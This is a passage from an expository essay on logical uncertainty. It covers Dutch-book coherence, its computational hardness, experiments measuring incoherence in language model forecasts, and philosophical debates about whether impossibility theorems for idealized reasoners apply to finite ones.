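Georgakopoulos and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method for sentences that have at most two parts each and don't connect the basic claims in loops. Their bound on its running time grows roughly as n⁶ log n, where n is the number of claims. For 1,000 claims, the bound is about 10¹⁹ steps, which would take about three centuries at a billion steps per second. A polynomial bound therefore doesn't guarantee that a reasoner can finish the check in practice.

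More importantly, the theorem applies only to probabilities that somebody else supplies. A reasoner that chooses its own probabilities can be perfectly coherent with little computation. It could store 1,000 assignments of true or false to a set of claims and, when asked about a sentence, report the fraction of assignments that make the sentence true. Its answers would be coherent for every propositional sentence about those claims.

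The difficulty returns when the reasoner's beliefs must also agree with everything it knows. If it knows all the rules for the exams, every combination it stores has to be a working timetable, and finding even one is the original hard problem. A reasoner without enough time to solve that problem can ignore some of its knowledge to stay coherent, or use all of it and risk incoherence.

### Almost coherent

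Allowing small errors requires a way to measure incoherence. A natural measure is the largest profit a bookie can guarantee per dollar staked, where a share that pays \$1 counts as a stake of \$1. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that this equals the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, where distance is the largest change in any one probability. In the example with the digits, the bookie makes 70 cents on three shares, or about 23 cents per dollar. The nearest coherent probabilities are two thirds each, which is also about 23 percentage points below 90%.

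Even a generous tolerance doesn't help in the worst case. This follows from a theorem Johan Håstad published in 2001 about sentences that each join three different basic claims, some of them negated, with "or". Unless P = NP, no fast method can always distinguish lists of such sentences that can all be true together from lists in which at most 88% can be true together.

A reasoner who gives every sentence on such a list a probability of 1 is coherent if the sentences can all be true together. If at most 88% of them can be, their average probability in any coherent distribution is at most 88%, so at least one of the reasoner's probabilities is too high by 12 points or more. A fast method that always detected when a bookie could make 12 cents per dollar would therefore tell the two kinds of list apart. For these lists, the difficulty ends at a tolerance of 12.5 points, because if a separate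 fair coin flip decides each basic claim, every sentence is true with probability 7/8, and so giving each one 87.5% is always coherent.

Another way to reduce the computation is to check only small groups of sentences. A list of 1,000 sentences has a manageable 166 million or so groups of three, but more than 10²³ groups of ten. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, matches each group size to a class of bookies who can bet on at most that many related sentences at once. For any fixed group size, the checks take polynomial time.

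Checking probabilities for coherence in small groups can miss a Dutch book. Suppose a reasoner sees five digits in a ring and gives 90% to each claim that one of two neighbours is odd and the other even. Any four of these probabilities are coherent. But the number of changes between odd and even around a ring is always even, so at most four of the claims can be true. A bookie who sells the reasoner a \$1 share in each claim collects \$4.50 and pays at most \$4, a profit of at least 10 cents per dollar of shares. With nine digits, the profit falls to about 1 cent per dollar, but the profit that small groups miss isn't always small. Håstad's theorem shows that if P ≠ NP, then for every fixed group size, some lists of probabilities pass all the checks and still allow a profit of 12 cents per dollar.

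Checking coherence remains hard even when the reasoner's probabilities are imprecise. *A logic for reasoning about upper probabilities* considers a reasoner that has a set of distributions and reports the highest probability that any of them gives to a sentence. Deciding whether any set of distributions could produce a given collection of such reports is still NP-complete.

### Asking for less

If no computationally feasible method achieves coherence on every list, one option is to weaken the demand for coherence. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a way to do this in 1967. His version of a Dutch book has to lose the person money in every case that is possible as far as they know, rather than in every logically possible case.

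Someone who hasn't noticed how the three sentences about digits are related has to allow for all three being true. In that case the bookie would collect \$2.70 and pay out \$3, so the bets don't yet look like a sure loss, and on Hacking's view the three 90% probabilities aren't a mistake. Once the person notices that the three sentences can't all be true, they have to change their probabilities. Similarly, someone may know every rule about the exams without knowing that no timetable satisfies them all, and Hacking would not fault their probabilities of 1/3.

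A reasoner with any amount of computing power can meet this demand, but so can one that never thinks about anything. The logical induction criterion avoids this problem by limiting the bookie's computing time instead, but it sets no deadline for the reasoner to improve. Dragonevskiy proposes a standard with explicit bounds, under which no bookie who bets on at most k related claims can guarantee a profit of more than ε per dollar. This standard restates coherence in finite terms, and one can test a system against it today.

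Accuracy is one reason for reasoners who never bet to care about these standards. Moving a set of incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones (those with the smallest sum of squared changes) lowers their total squared error, whatever the truth is. For example, changing 90% on each sentence about the digits to two thirds lowers the total from 0.83 to 0.67 if two of them are true, and from 2.43 to 1.33 if none are. Only the total is guaranteed to improve, since 90% is more accurate than two thirds for any sentence that is true.

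### Betting against language models

Language models will give a probability for almost anything, so researchers can calculate how much money a bookie could make from their answers. They can do this before finding out which answers were right.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models' forecasts followed ten rules, such as that the probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 100%. Most of the models answered 5,000 groups of related questions about future events, one question at a time. A model failed a test if a bookie could profit from its answers at least as much as from someone who gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation tests and 56% of the tests that only rephrased a question.

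Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. With GPT-4o mini, this improved consistency on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and it didn't reliably make the forecasts more accurate. The accuracy guarantee covers only the total error of the adjusted answers, so the one answer the forecaster returns need not be more accurate.

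Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including much newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Four basic ranges can be combined into 14 events, and they asked each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Models that allowed less profit were usually more accurate.

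In one example, the answers were 40% for a stock return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 38.33% for one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% for one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall 3.34 percentage points short. A bookie who buys a third of a share in each narrow range and sells a third of a share in the wide one gains 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does.

NP-completeness doesn't explain any of this incoherence, because to be coherent about all 14 events, a model only has to choose four numbers that sum to 1 and add up the ones it needs. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, the profit fell almost to what rounding would produce. It rose when they asked the questions separately and added a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Giving the model the number of past returns in each range lowered the profit, but telling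 it to count them itself raised the profit considerably.

With the number of questions held fixed, sets with one more logical relation between the questions allowed about 0.1 cents more profit per dollar for questions linking two stocks, and 0.2 cents more for questions linking two days. This result looks more like a computational limit, but each extra relation is also one more equation that ordinary errors can violate, so profit would rise even if the individual answers were no worse.

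Dragonevskiy describes another cause, unrelated to computing time. Suppose half the people who wrote a model's training text assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts the text perfectly might give the claim 60% when a question is in one style and 40% when it is in the other. A bookie can buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true from the model at 40 cents, sell it back at 60 cents and keep the difference. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the model already predicts its training text correctly.

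Dragonevskiy also trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to avoid guaranteed losses. The first experiment added a penalty for the bookie's profit to ordinary training on known facts, and some runs became coherent in useless ways, such as giving every claim 50%. The second experiment used a smaller penalty, kept the best version from each run, and also penalized squared error on claims in the bets when their truth was known. The median profit on negations fell to 0.15 cents per dollar, compared with 28 cents after training on the facts alone, and the model was no less accurate. At 7 billion parameters the results were less stable, and one of four runs lost most of its accuracy. The models were small and the claims were short and simple, but the results suggest that much of the incoherence in current systems can be removed with little computation.

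### Confidence about open problems

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to logical uncertainty than work on stock returns, which aren't mathematical facts. In August 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The conjectures were in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved spaces. The model gave a probability for each, then worked on them until September 1, with access to the literature and several copies of itself.

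Khaitan and colleagues removed problems that somebody had already solved or that had no clear statement, which left 87. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled 9. Its average squared error was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The probabilities still contained some information, since the model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and only 5 of the other 70.

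There were only nine successes, and several were closely related, so a somewhat different list could have produced a noticeably different ranking. The model also chose the problems itself, which made it more likely to pick ones whose difficulty it underestimated. But the gap between 54 and 9 is too large to be explained by bad luck.

These probabilities are about whether the model will find a proof or a counterexample, not whether the conjecture is true. A mathematician can be 99% sure that Goldbach's conjecture is true and still think they have almost no chance of proving it. To measure calibration about truth, researchers would have to record a model's probabilities that many conjectures are true and wait for somebody to settle them. The settled conjectures would probably be easier than the rest, so good calibration on them might not carry over to those that stay open.

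### Getting closer to the limit

Testing how NP-completeness affects a real system would require questions for which coherence is hard to compute. The tester could use exam timetables with more and more exams, and measure how the guaranteed profit changes with the computing time the system is given. On large enough timetables, the tester wouldn't be able to calculate the profit either. The tester could get around this by writing a timetable first and then inventing students whose exams don't clash in it, so that the probabilities of 1/3 are known to be coherent. But problems made this way may be easier than the hardest ones.

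Results from such a test can't confirm the theorem, because it concerns every possible fast method on every list. A system that did badly might be using a poor method that somebody could improve, and one that did well might still fail on harder timetables. The results can show how incoherent a given system is on the questions its users ask, and whether more computing time makes it less so.

Tests can't confirm or refute claims about infinite limits, because any finite record of probabilities is compatible with every possible limit and with having no limit. Suppose every model released over the next ten years gives 99% to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Their successors' answers could still approach 100%, settle at 90% or swing back and forth forever. A single model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its answers doesn't define an infinite sequence of estimates unless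 someone specifies how the sequence would continue.

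## Telling a limit on reasoners from a flaw of the formalism

No experiment can settle whether a theorem about infinite limits matters to finite reasoners, so people have to argue about it. In 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project asked twelve reviewers to assess three MIRI papers, including *Inductive Coherence*, before deciding on a grant. Soares published replies to their comments.

One reviewer expected real agents to be "heuristic reasoners", which use logic when it helps but don't work mainly by proving theorems. This reviewer doubted that obstacles like Löb's theorem would matter to such agents. The reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* thought behavior in the limit was the wrong thing to study, and wanted to know "if a fixed system is behaving reasonably or not".

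As an example of better research, this reviewer gave a repair to Q-learning, a popular method for programs to learn the value of actions from rewards. Q-learning systematically overestimates these values. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the program's estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The program takes the highest of the ten estimates as the value of the best action, and that estimate averages about 1.5. Double Q-learning removes most of this bias by using one set of estimates to pick the action and another to value it. Researchers can find, measure and correct this fault in a finite system without mentioning a limit.

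Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, though he thought machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it. He granted that sound probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't run into anything like Löb's obstacle, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time. But he rejected the argument from heuristics, writing that if heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. He added that diagonalization, the method behind the do-the-opposite programs, isn't specific to systems based on logic.

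In an email that Soares attached, Yudkowsky argues for solving the unbounded problem first. His example is utility indifference, which means making an AI system indifferent to whether anyone presses its off switch. Researchers first have to notice that this is an open problem, then solve it for agents with unlimited computing power, and only much later find a version that works with the machine learning methods of the day. Stuart Armstrong's original proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky counts it as progress because people who know about it won't repeat its mistake. Soares similarly describes imagining a design that runs on a Jupiter-sized computer and looking for obstacles that nobody can overcome even in principle. When a reviewer objected that searching through all proofs takes exponential time, Soares replied that the existing ideals of induction can't be computed at all, so "doubly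 exponential" was an improvement.

In logical uncertainty, removing the limits on a reasoner's resources often makes its task harder as well, so an impossibility proved for unlimited reasoners may not hold for limited ones. Starting with unlimited resources makes sense if they only make a problem easier, because anything impossible with them is then impossible for a real computer too. The sentence L, "my probability for L is below 0.5", produces a contradiction only for a reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion from its own answer. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to trusting proofs of every length, which nobody with a finite computer needs to do. Yudkowsky himself expects only the simple core of a solution to carry over to real systems.

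### Near misses

A theorem that rules out an ideal may still allow close approximations to it. For example, no fraction equals the square root of 2, but fractions can come as close to it as anyone likes. Other theorems rule out close approximations too. No program can give every provable sentence a probability above 0.6 and every refutable one a probability below 0.4, so lowering the target from certainty to 60% doesn't make it achievable.

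A coherent reasoner can know its own probabilities to within any margin but not exactly, much as fractions can approximate the square root of 2 but never equal it. Trust in one's own proofs is similar, because Peano arithmetic can prove that its proofs are sound up to any chosen length, though not for all lengths at once. Soares's inference fails in both cases because approximations work even though the ideal is impossible.

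The inference holds for predictors with a deadline. A neural network with fixed weights is a program, so another program can run it and do the opposite of what it predicts. Soares was right that diagonalization applies whether the network reasons by logic, by heuristics or by a method nobody understands.

Trolling doesn't require the reasoner to be a perfect Bayesian either. Suppose a reasoner updates only approximately, so that each of the troll's theorems multiplies the odds of S by 0.55 instead of 0.5. Ten theorems still lower the probability of S from 50% to about 0.25%.

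Whether a reasoner can get close to certainty about true universal claims depends on what counts as close. A coherent distribution that a program can approximate cannot be almost certain of every true universal claim, just as it cannot be certain of them all. But it can be almost certain that the next trillion swans are white, which is usually what a reasoner who acts on particular cases needs.

The results on convergence times and on the computation needed for coherence are about methods that must succeed on every input. No program can give even an overestimate of the waiting time for every sentence, and if P ≠ NP, no fast method detects every loss of 12 cents per dollar. But designers of heuristics rarely promise success on every input. A college's timetabling software only has to handle that college's exams, not the worst set anyone could devise. Designers' reliance on heuristics is therefore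 a better reason for optimism than Soares allowed, provided nobody chooses the inputs to cause trouble.

### An ideal whose approximations lack its virtues

Even if an ideal works well, approximations to it may not. Solomonoff prediction, which uses the universal semimeasure that logical inductors dominate in the limit, is an example.

Solomonoff's predictor favours sequences that short programs can produce, but which programs are short depends on the programming language. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In some contrived languages it's longer, so predictors based on the two languages may expect different digits after ten zeros. Defenders reply that the choice of language matters less and less, because the predictors almost certainly come to agree as data accumulate. Critics also object that no program can compute the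 predictor, and defenders reply that programs can approximate it.

But the approximations don't have to agree with one another, however much data they receive. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. For any such predictor B, a program can generate a sequence by always adding the binary digit to which B gives the lower probability. B then gives the first n digits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so it gives the whole sequence probability 0.

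A different predictor, A, can give a positive probability to the sequence that B rules out. Suppose A gives it a probability of 1% and otherwise expects fair coin tosses. After twenty digits of that sequence, A is 99.99% sure that it will continue forever, while B still gives it no chance. A and B have seen the same data, and more data only increases their disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that if one predictor gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give a positive probability to the two of them approaching total disagreement.

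A defender could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but then all of them would miss some computable pattern, and Solomonoff prediction was meant to detect every such pattern. A defender could also say that the ideal probabilities are the reasoner's real opinions and that the approximations are only reports of them. It's hard to see what would make this true of a physical machine, which can act only on numbers it can compute.

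The reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* noticed a similar gap between ideal and practice in uniform coherence. A uniformly coherent system with a finite budget may be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as more computing time would correct it. But a system that never detects some kinds of pattern may be safe if its uncertainty is well calibrated. In both cases, one has to examine the finite system itself.

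### Infinite magnets and long ellipsoids

Philosophers of physics have argued over a similar problem for decades. Standard theory predicts perfectly sharp phase transitions, such as boiling, only for systems with infinitely many particles, but real systems have finitely many. John Earman proposed in 2004 that an effect isn't real if it disappears when the idealization is removed. By that standard, an impossibility that appears only for reasoners with infinite time isn't a limit on real reasoners.

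Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, explains why it can be risky to treat an infinite system as a very large finite one. He uses "approximation" to mean an inexact description of a system, and "idealization" to mean a different system, real or imaginary, that resembles the first. If a ball of radius 1 stretches into an ever longer capsule, its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1. If the ball stretches into an ever longer ellipsoid instead, the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The ellipsoid also becomes an infinite cylinder in the limit, so using the cylinder to model a very long ellipsoid would give a ratio about 15% too low.

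The reasoner stays at most 75% sure that all swans are white, yet becomes almost certain that the next trillion are. This reasoner is like the ellipsoid, because its confidence in the infinite claim is a poor guide to how it will bet on any finite number of swans.

Sometimes a large finite system already behaves almost like the infinite one. Jeremy Butterfield calls this emergence before the limit, and Norton illustrates it with the function (x/L)²ⁿ. For n = 1 its graph is a gentle bowl, and in the limit it becomes a box with vertical walls at L and −L. At n = 1,000 the walls are already nearly vertical, since the function is about two billionths at 99% of L and about 440 million at 101% of L. Demski's troll produces an effect of this kind, because it needs only a few theorems to make a probability swing widely once, though it needs infinitely many to keep the probability swinging forever.

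Earman's principle can also mislead. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems* (2013) describes an apparent violation of it "by a wide margin". A real magnet points in some direction, but the textbook explanation works only for an infinite magnet, since the lowest-energy state of an ideal finite one has no preferred direction. Real magnets, though, are never perfectly isolated, and a tiny stray field is enough to set the direction of a large one. Making the magnet finite but leaving it perfectly isolated removes only one of the two idealizations. Similarly, giving a reasoner a deadline but leaving its opponents with unlimited computing power removes only half of the idealization.

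Nobody can remove every idealization. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that the usual philosophical account of removing them is itself too idealized. They think scientists can check an idealization without fully reversing it. For logical uncertainty, this means a finite restatement can be informative even if it still assumes, say, a computer that never makes an error.

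### Which assumption to blame

An impossibility theorem, which physicists call a no-go theorem, shows that a set of assumptions is inconsistent but not which one is wrong. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, concludes that people have often drawn lessons from such theorems that the theorems don't support. The fault may lie with the goal, with an assumption about the world, or with the mathematics that represents them.

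Dardashti's thesis uses as its case study the attempt to combine the symmetries of space and time with the internal symmetries of particles. In the 1960s, physicists proved that these could be combined only in a trivial way. Their proofs represented symmetries by one kind of algebra. Supersymmetry uses a broader kind, to which the theorems don't apply, so physicists could still pursue the same goal by changing the algebra.

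Haag's theorem is another result about mathematical tools. It shows that a standard way of modelling interacting particles in quantum field theory rests on inconsistent assumptions, even though particles do interact. Speakers at a 2022 symposium, *what good is a no go theorem*, proposed alternatives to a pessimistic reading of the theorem.

A theorem can also stop applying when the question changes. Bell's theorem rules out explaining certain quantum statistics by purely local causes. Cuffaro (2016), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that some theorems of this type "have no force" when the question is which classical systems people can build to reproduce those statistics. An engineer can let a device's parts exchange messages, which an explanation by local causes doesn't allow.

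A theorem about logical uncertainty reveals a limit on reasoners if the same problem arises under every reasonable way of stating the goal. If changing the representation removes the problem and still achieves the goal, the theorem reveals a flaw of the formalism. One such change is to replace exact self-knowledge with knowledge to within open intervals. Another is Eisenstat's choice to update on announcements instead of theorems.

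### Four tests

Four questions help to separate limits from flaws, and none of them requires a working system:

- Does a finite restatement of the theorem hold, and with what numbers?
- Could a finite reasoner ever have had the property that the theorem forces it to give up?
- Do sentences like those in the proof come up in real decisions?
- Does a known method avoid the problem at small cost?

A consequence is an artifact of idealization if we can make it disappear, without losing anything important, by replacing an assumption that no finite reasoner meets with one that a finite reasoner could meet.

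The question about cost matters because most people's goals are flexible. The computer scientist Nancy Lynch wrote in 1989 that developers often keep working on a problem after someone has proved it impossible (recalled by uvdn7 in *what good are impossibility results*). She didn't think this was necessarily stubbornness, since they may be content with something slightly different from what the theorem rules out.

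### What bounded reasoners ought to do

Asking whether a finite reasoner could have had the property leads to a dispute about reasoners' duties. It seems unfair to call reasoners irrational for not doing what none of them can do. Josiah Lopez-Wild uses this principle in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* to derive standards for bounded reasoners from results about computability.

Lopez-Wild wants to avoid two difficulties. The first is Jennifer Carr's objection that theories of bounded rationality excuse some weaknesses, such as a small memory, but not others, such as prejudice, and that only convention separates them. David Thorstad replies that the fixed architecture of a mind provides a principled distinction, but his view leads to the second difficulty, that what is rational varies with a reasoner's abilities. Lopez-Wild proposes one standard for everyone. He ignores differences in speed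 and memory and considers only what no program can do. He holds that if no program can meet a demand, no real reasoner is obliged to meet it, but he notes that this doesn't create a duty to do the opposite.

The principle that "ought implies can" is reasonable, but it is odd to apply it only to limits of computability. In principle, a program can check by brute force whether beliefs about 100 basic claims are coherent, but no person can, so the principle should excuse people from this too. Excusing them brings back the differences between reasoners that Lopez-Wild hoped to avoid.

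His own example also shows how a result about computability can depend on the formalism. De Finetti thought that someone could reasonably believe in a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability 0 and all of them together have probability 1. Suppose a program must calculate the probability that the winning number is in some set, and learns from an endless list whether the set contains 0, whether it contains 1, and so on. The program must commit to an estimate at some point, perhaps after learning that the set contains the first thousand numbers. The set may then turn out to contain every number, or only those thousand, so the estimate can be badly wrong.

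People usually get a finite description instead, such as "every number except 3 and 7". If the sets are limited to those that are finite or leave out finitely many numbers, a program can read the description of any such set and return probability 0 if the set is finite and 1 if it isn't. These probabilities add up over finitely many sets that don't overlap, but not over infinitely many. Lopez-Wild's theorem is meant to cover this collection of sets and rule out such a program, so the theorem is false as he states it. His proof wrongly assumes that the sets {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on approach the set of all numbers in the topology he uses. In that topology, the set of all numbers has a neighbourhood that contains none of them.

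The argument about the endless list is still correct, so programs that receive sets in that form do face a limit. Whether the limit applies to a given reasoner depends on how the reasoner gets its information, so Lopez-Wild's conclusion that bounded reasoners can't have credences of this kind doesn't follow.

### The six cases

The table applies the four tests to the six results about logical uncertainty.

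| Result | Finite restatement | Could a finite reasoner have had what it gives up? | Do the sentences come up? | Way out and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty about every true universal claim conflicts with coherence | Fails: with explicit bounds, a reasoner can run D and check | Only by being certain of some false claims too | Rarely: they concern the reasoner's own future estimates | Give up certainty. Bets on particular cases hardly change, but long arguments from universal lemmas get weaker |
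| No program can compute when probabilities become accurate | Fails if proofs have at most a million characters: day one million is late enough | Yes, but a waiting time that long is useless | The proof's own sentences rarely do, but unproved claims with no known deadline are common | Limit the number of mistakes, for example to 20,000 for one of 1,000 traders. This works only if proofs arrive fairly soon |
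| A troll can move a Bayesian's probabilities forever | Holds: 20 theorems move a probability from 50% to one in a million | Yes for small sets of claims; otherwise the calculations may take too long | Surprising implications are common, hostile informants less so | Also learn the unconditional facts in each proof. This is cheap, but doesn't help when a proof really uses S |
| No coherent reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly | The contradiction disappears, but every deterministic predictor is off by at least 1/2 on some program that runs slightly longer than it does | No: it can't draw every conclusion from an answer before giving it | Yes, if others can copy the reasoner or react to its forecasts | Accept imprecise self-knowledge, and toss a private coin against opponents. The coin is right only half the time |
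| A theory can't vouch for all its own proofs | Fails for any fixed length, but ruling out contradictions of up to a million characters takes a proof of about 2,500 to a million characters | No, and it only needs to trust proofs up to some length | Yes: forgotten lemmas and successor programs | Start about 3 billion levels up for a century of handovers every second. A few lines of code describe the axioms |
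| No fast method checks every list for coherence | Already finite for each list, if P ≠ NP; a tolerance of 12 cents per dollar doesn't help | Yes for 20 basic claims, not by brute force for 100 | Yes: exam timetables | Choose coherent probabilities oneself. This is cheap, but may mean ignoring some of what one knows |

The conflict over universal claims is most clearly a flaw of the formalism. The finite version of the result fails, the sentences it relies on are strange, and a reasoner that gives up certainty loses little when it bets. The clearest limit on reasoners is the computational difficulty of being coherent, since it arises without assuming an infinite reasoner or using sentences about the reasoner itself.

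The answers in the other rows are mixed, partly because a theorem and its finite counterpart can be quite different facts. The contradiction about exact self-knowledge disappears when the reasoner has a deadline, but the do-the-opposite program remains. A designer who learned only that the contradiction was an artifact might wrongly conclude that copies of the program were harmless.

### How the tests can mislead

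A finite restatement may be true but matter only at sizes nobody will ever reach. Critch's proof that two FairBots cooperate may be an example, since its unknown threshold could be a thousand characters, or it could be more characters than there are atoms in the universe.

Even the result about coherence, which looks practical in the table, depends on an infinite limit. "No fast method" means that no method's running time stays below a polynomial as lists grow without end. A method that takes 1.001ⁿ steps on a list of n claims isn't fast in this sense, yet it would need only about 22,000 steps for 10,000 claims. So P ≠ NP wouldn't imply that any particular college will have trouble with its timetable. Researchers' belief that large instances are hard rests partly on empirical evidence rather than proof, since decades of attempts have produced no method that copes with all of them.

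Limiting the length of questions gives little protection if the reasoner is allowed to look things up. A do-the-opposite program is longer than the reasoner it contains, and no user will type in a question that long. But a user can refer to the program in five words, as "the program in this file".

Asking whether a finite reasoner could have had a property may dismiss too much, so one has to repeat the test for weaker versions of the property. No finite reasoner can be coherent about every sentence of arithmetic, but it can be coherent about a few of them. The reasoner with incoherent opinions about three digits of π could have had this weaker coherence, and without it was sure to lose money.

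Strange sentences can also show that what we want is confused. In 1901, Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. This set is a member of itself exactly when it isn't. Nobody needed it to count or measure anything, and mathematicians could have agreed never to mention it. Instead, they gave up the principle that every description defines a set, because the example showed that they hadn't understood what they were assuming.

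The sentence about a price below 80 cents does something similar for logical uncertainty. Few people will ever bet on it, but someone who had considered only ordinary conjectures might have assumed that being accurate and not losing money to traders were the same goal. A forecaster whose published numbers change what people do may have to choose between them.
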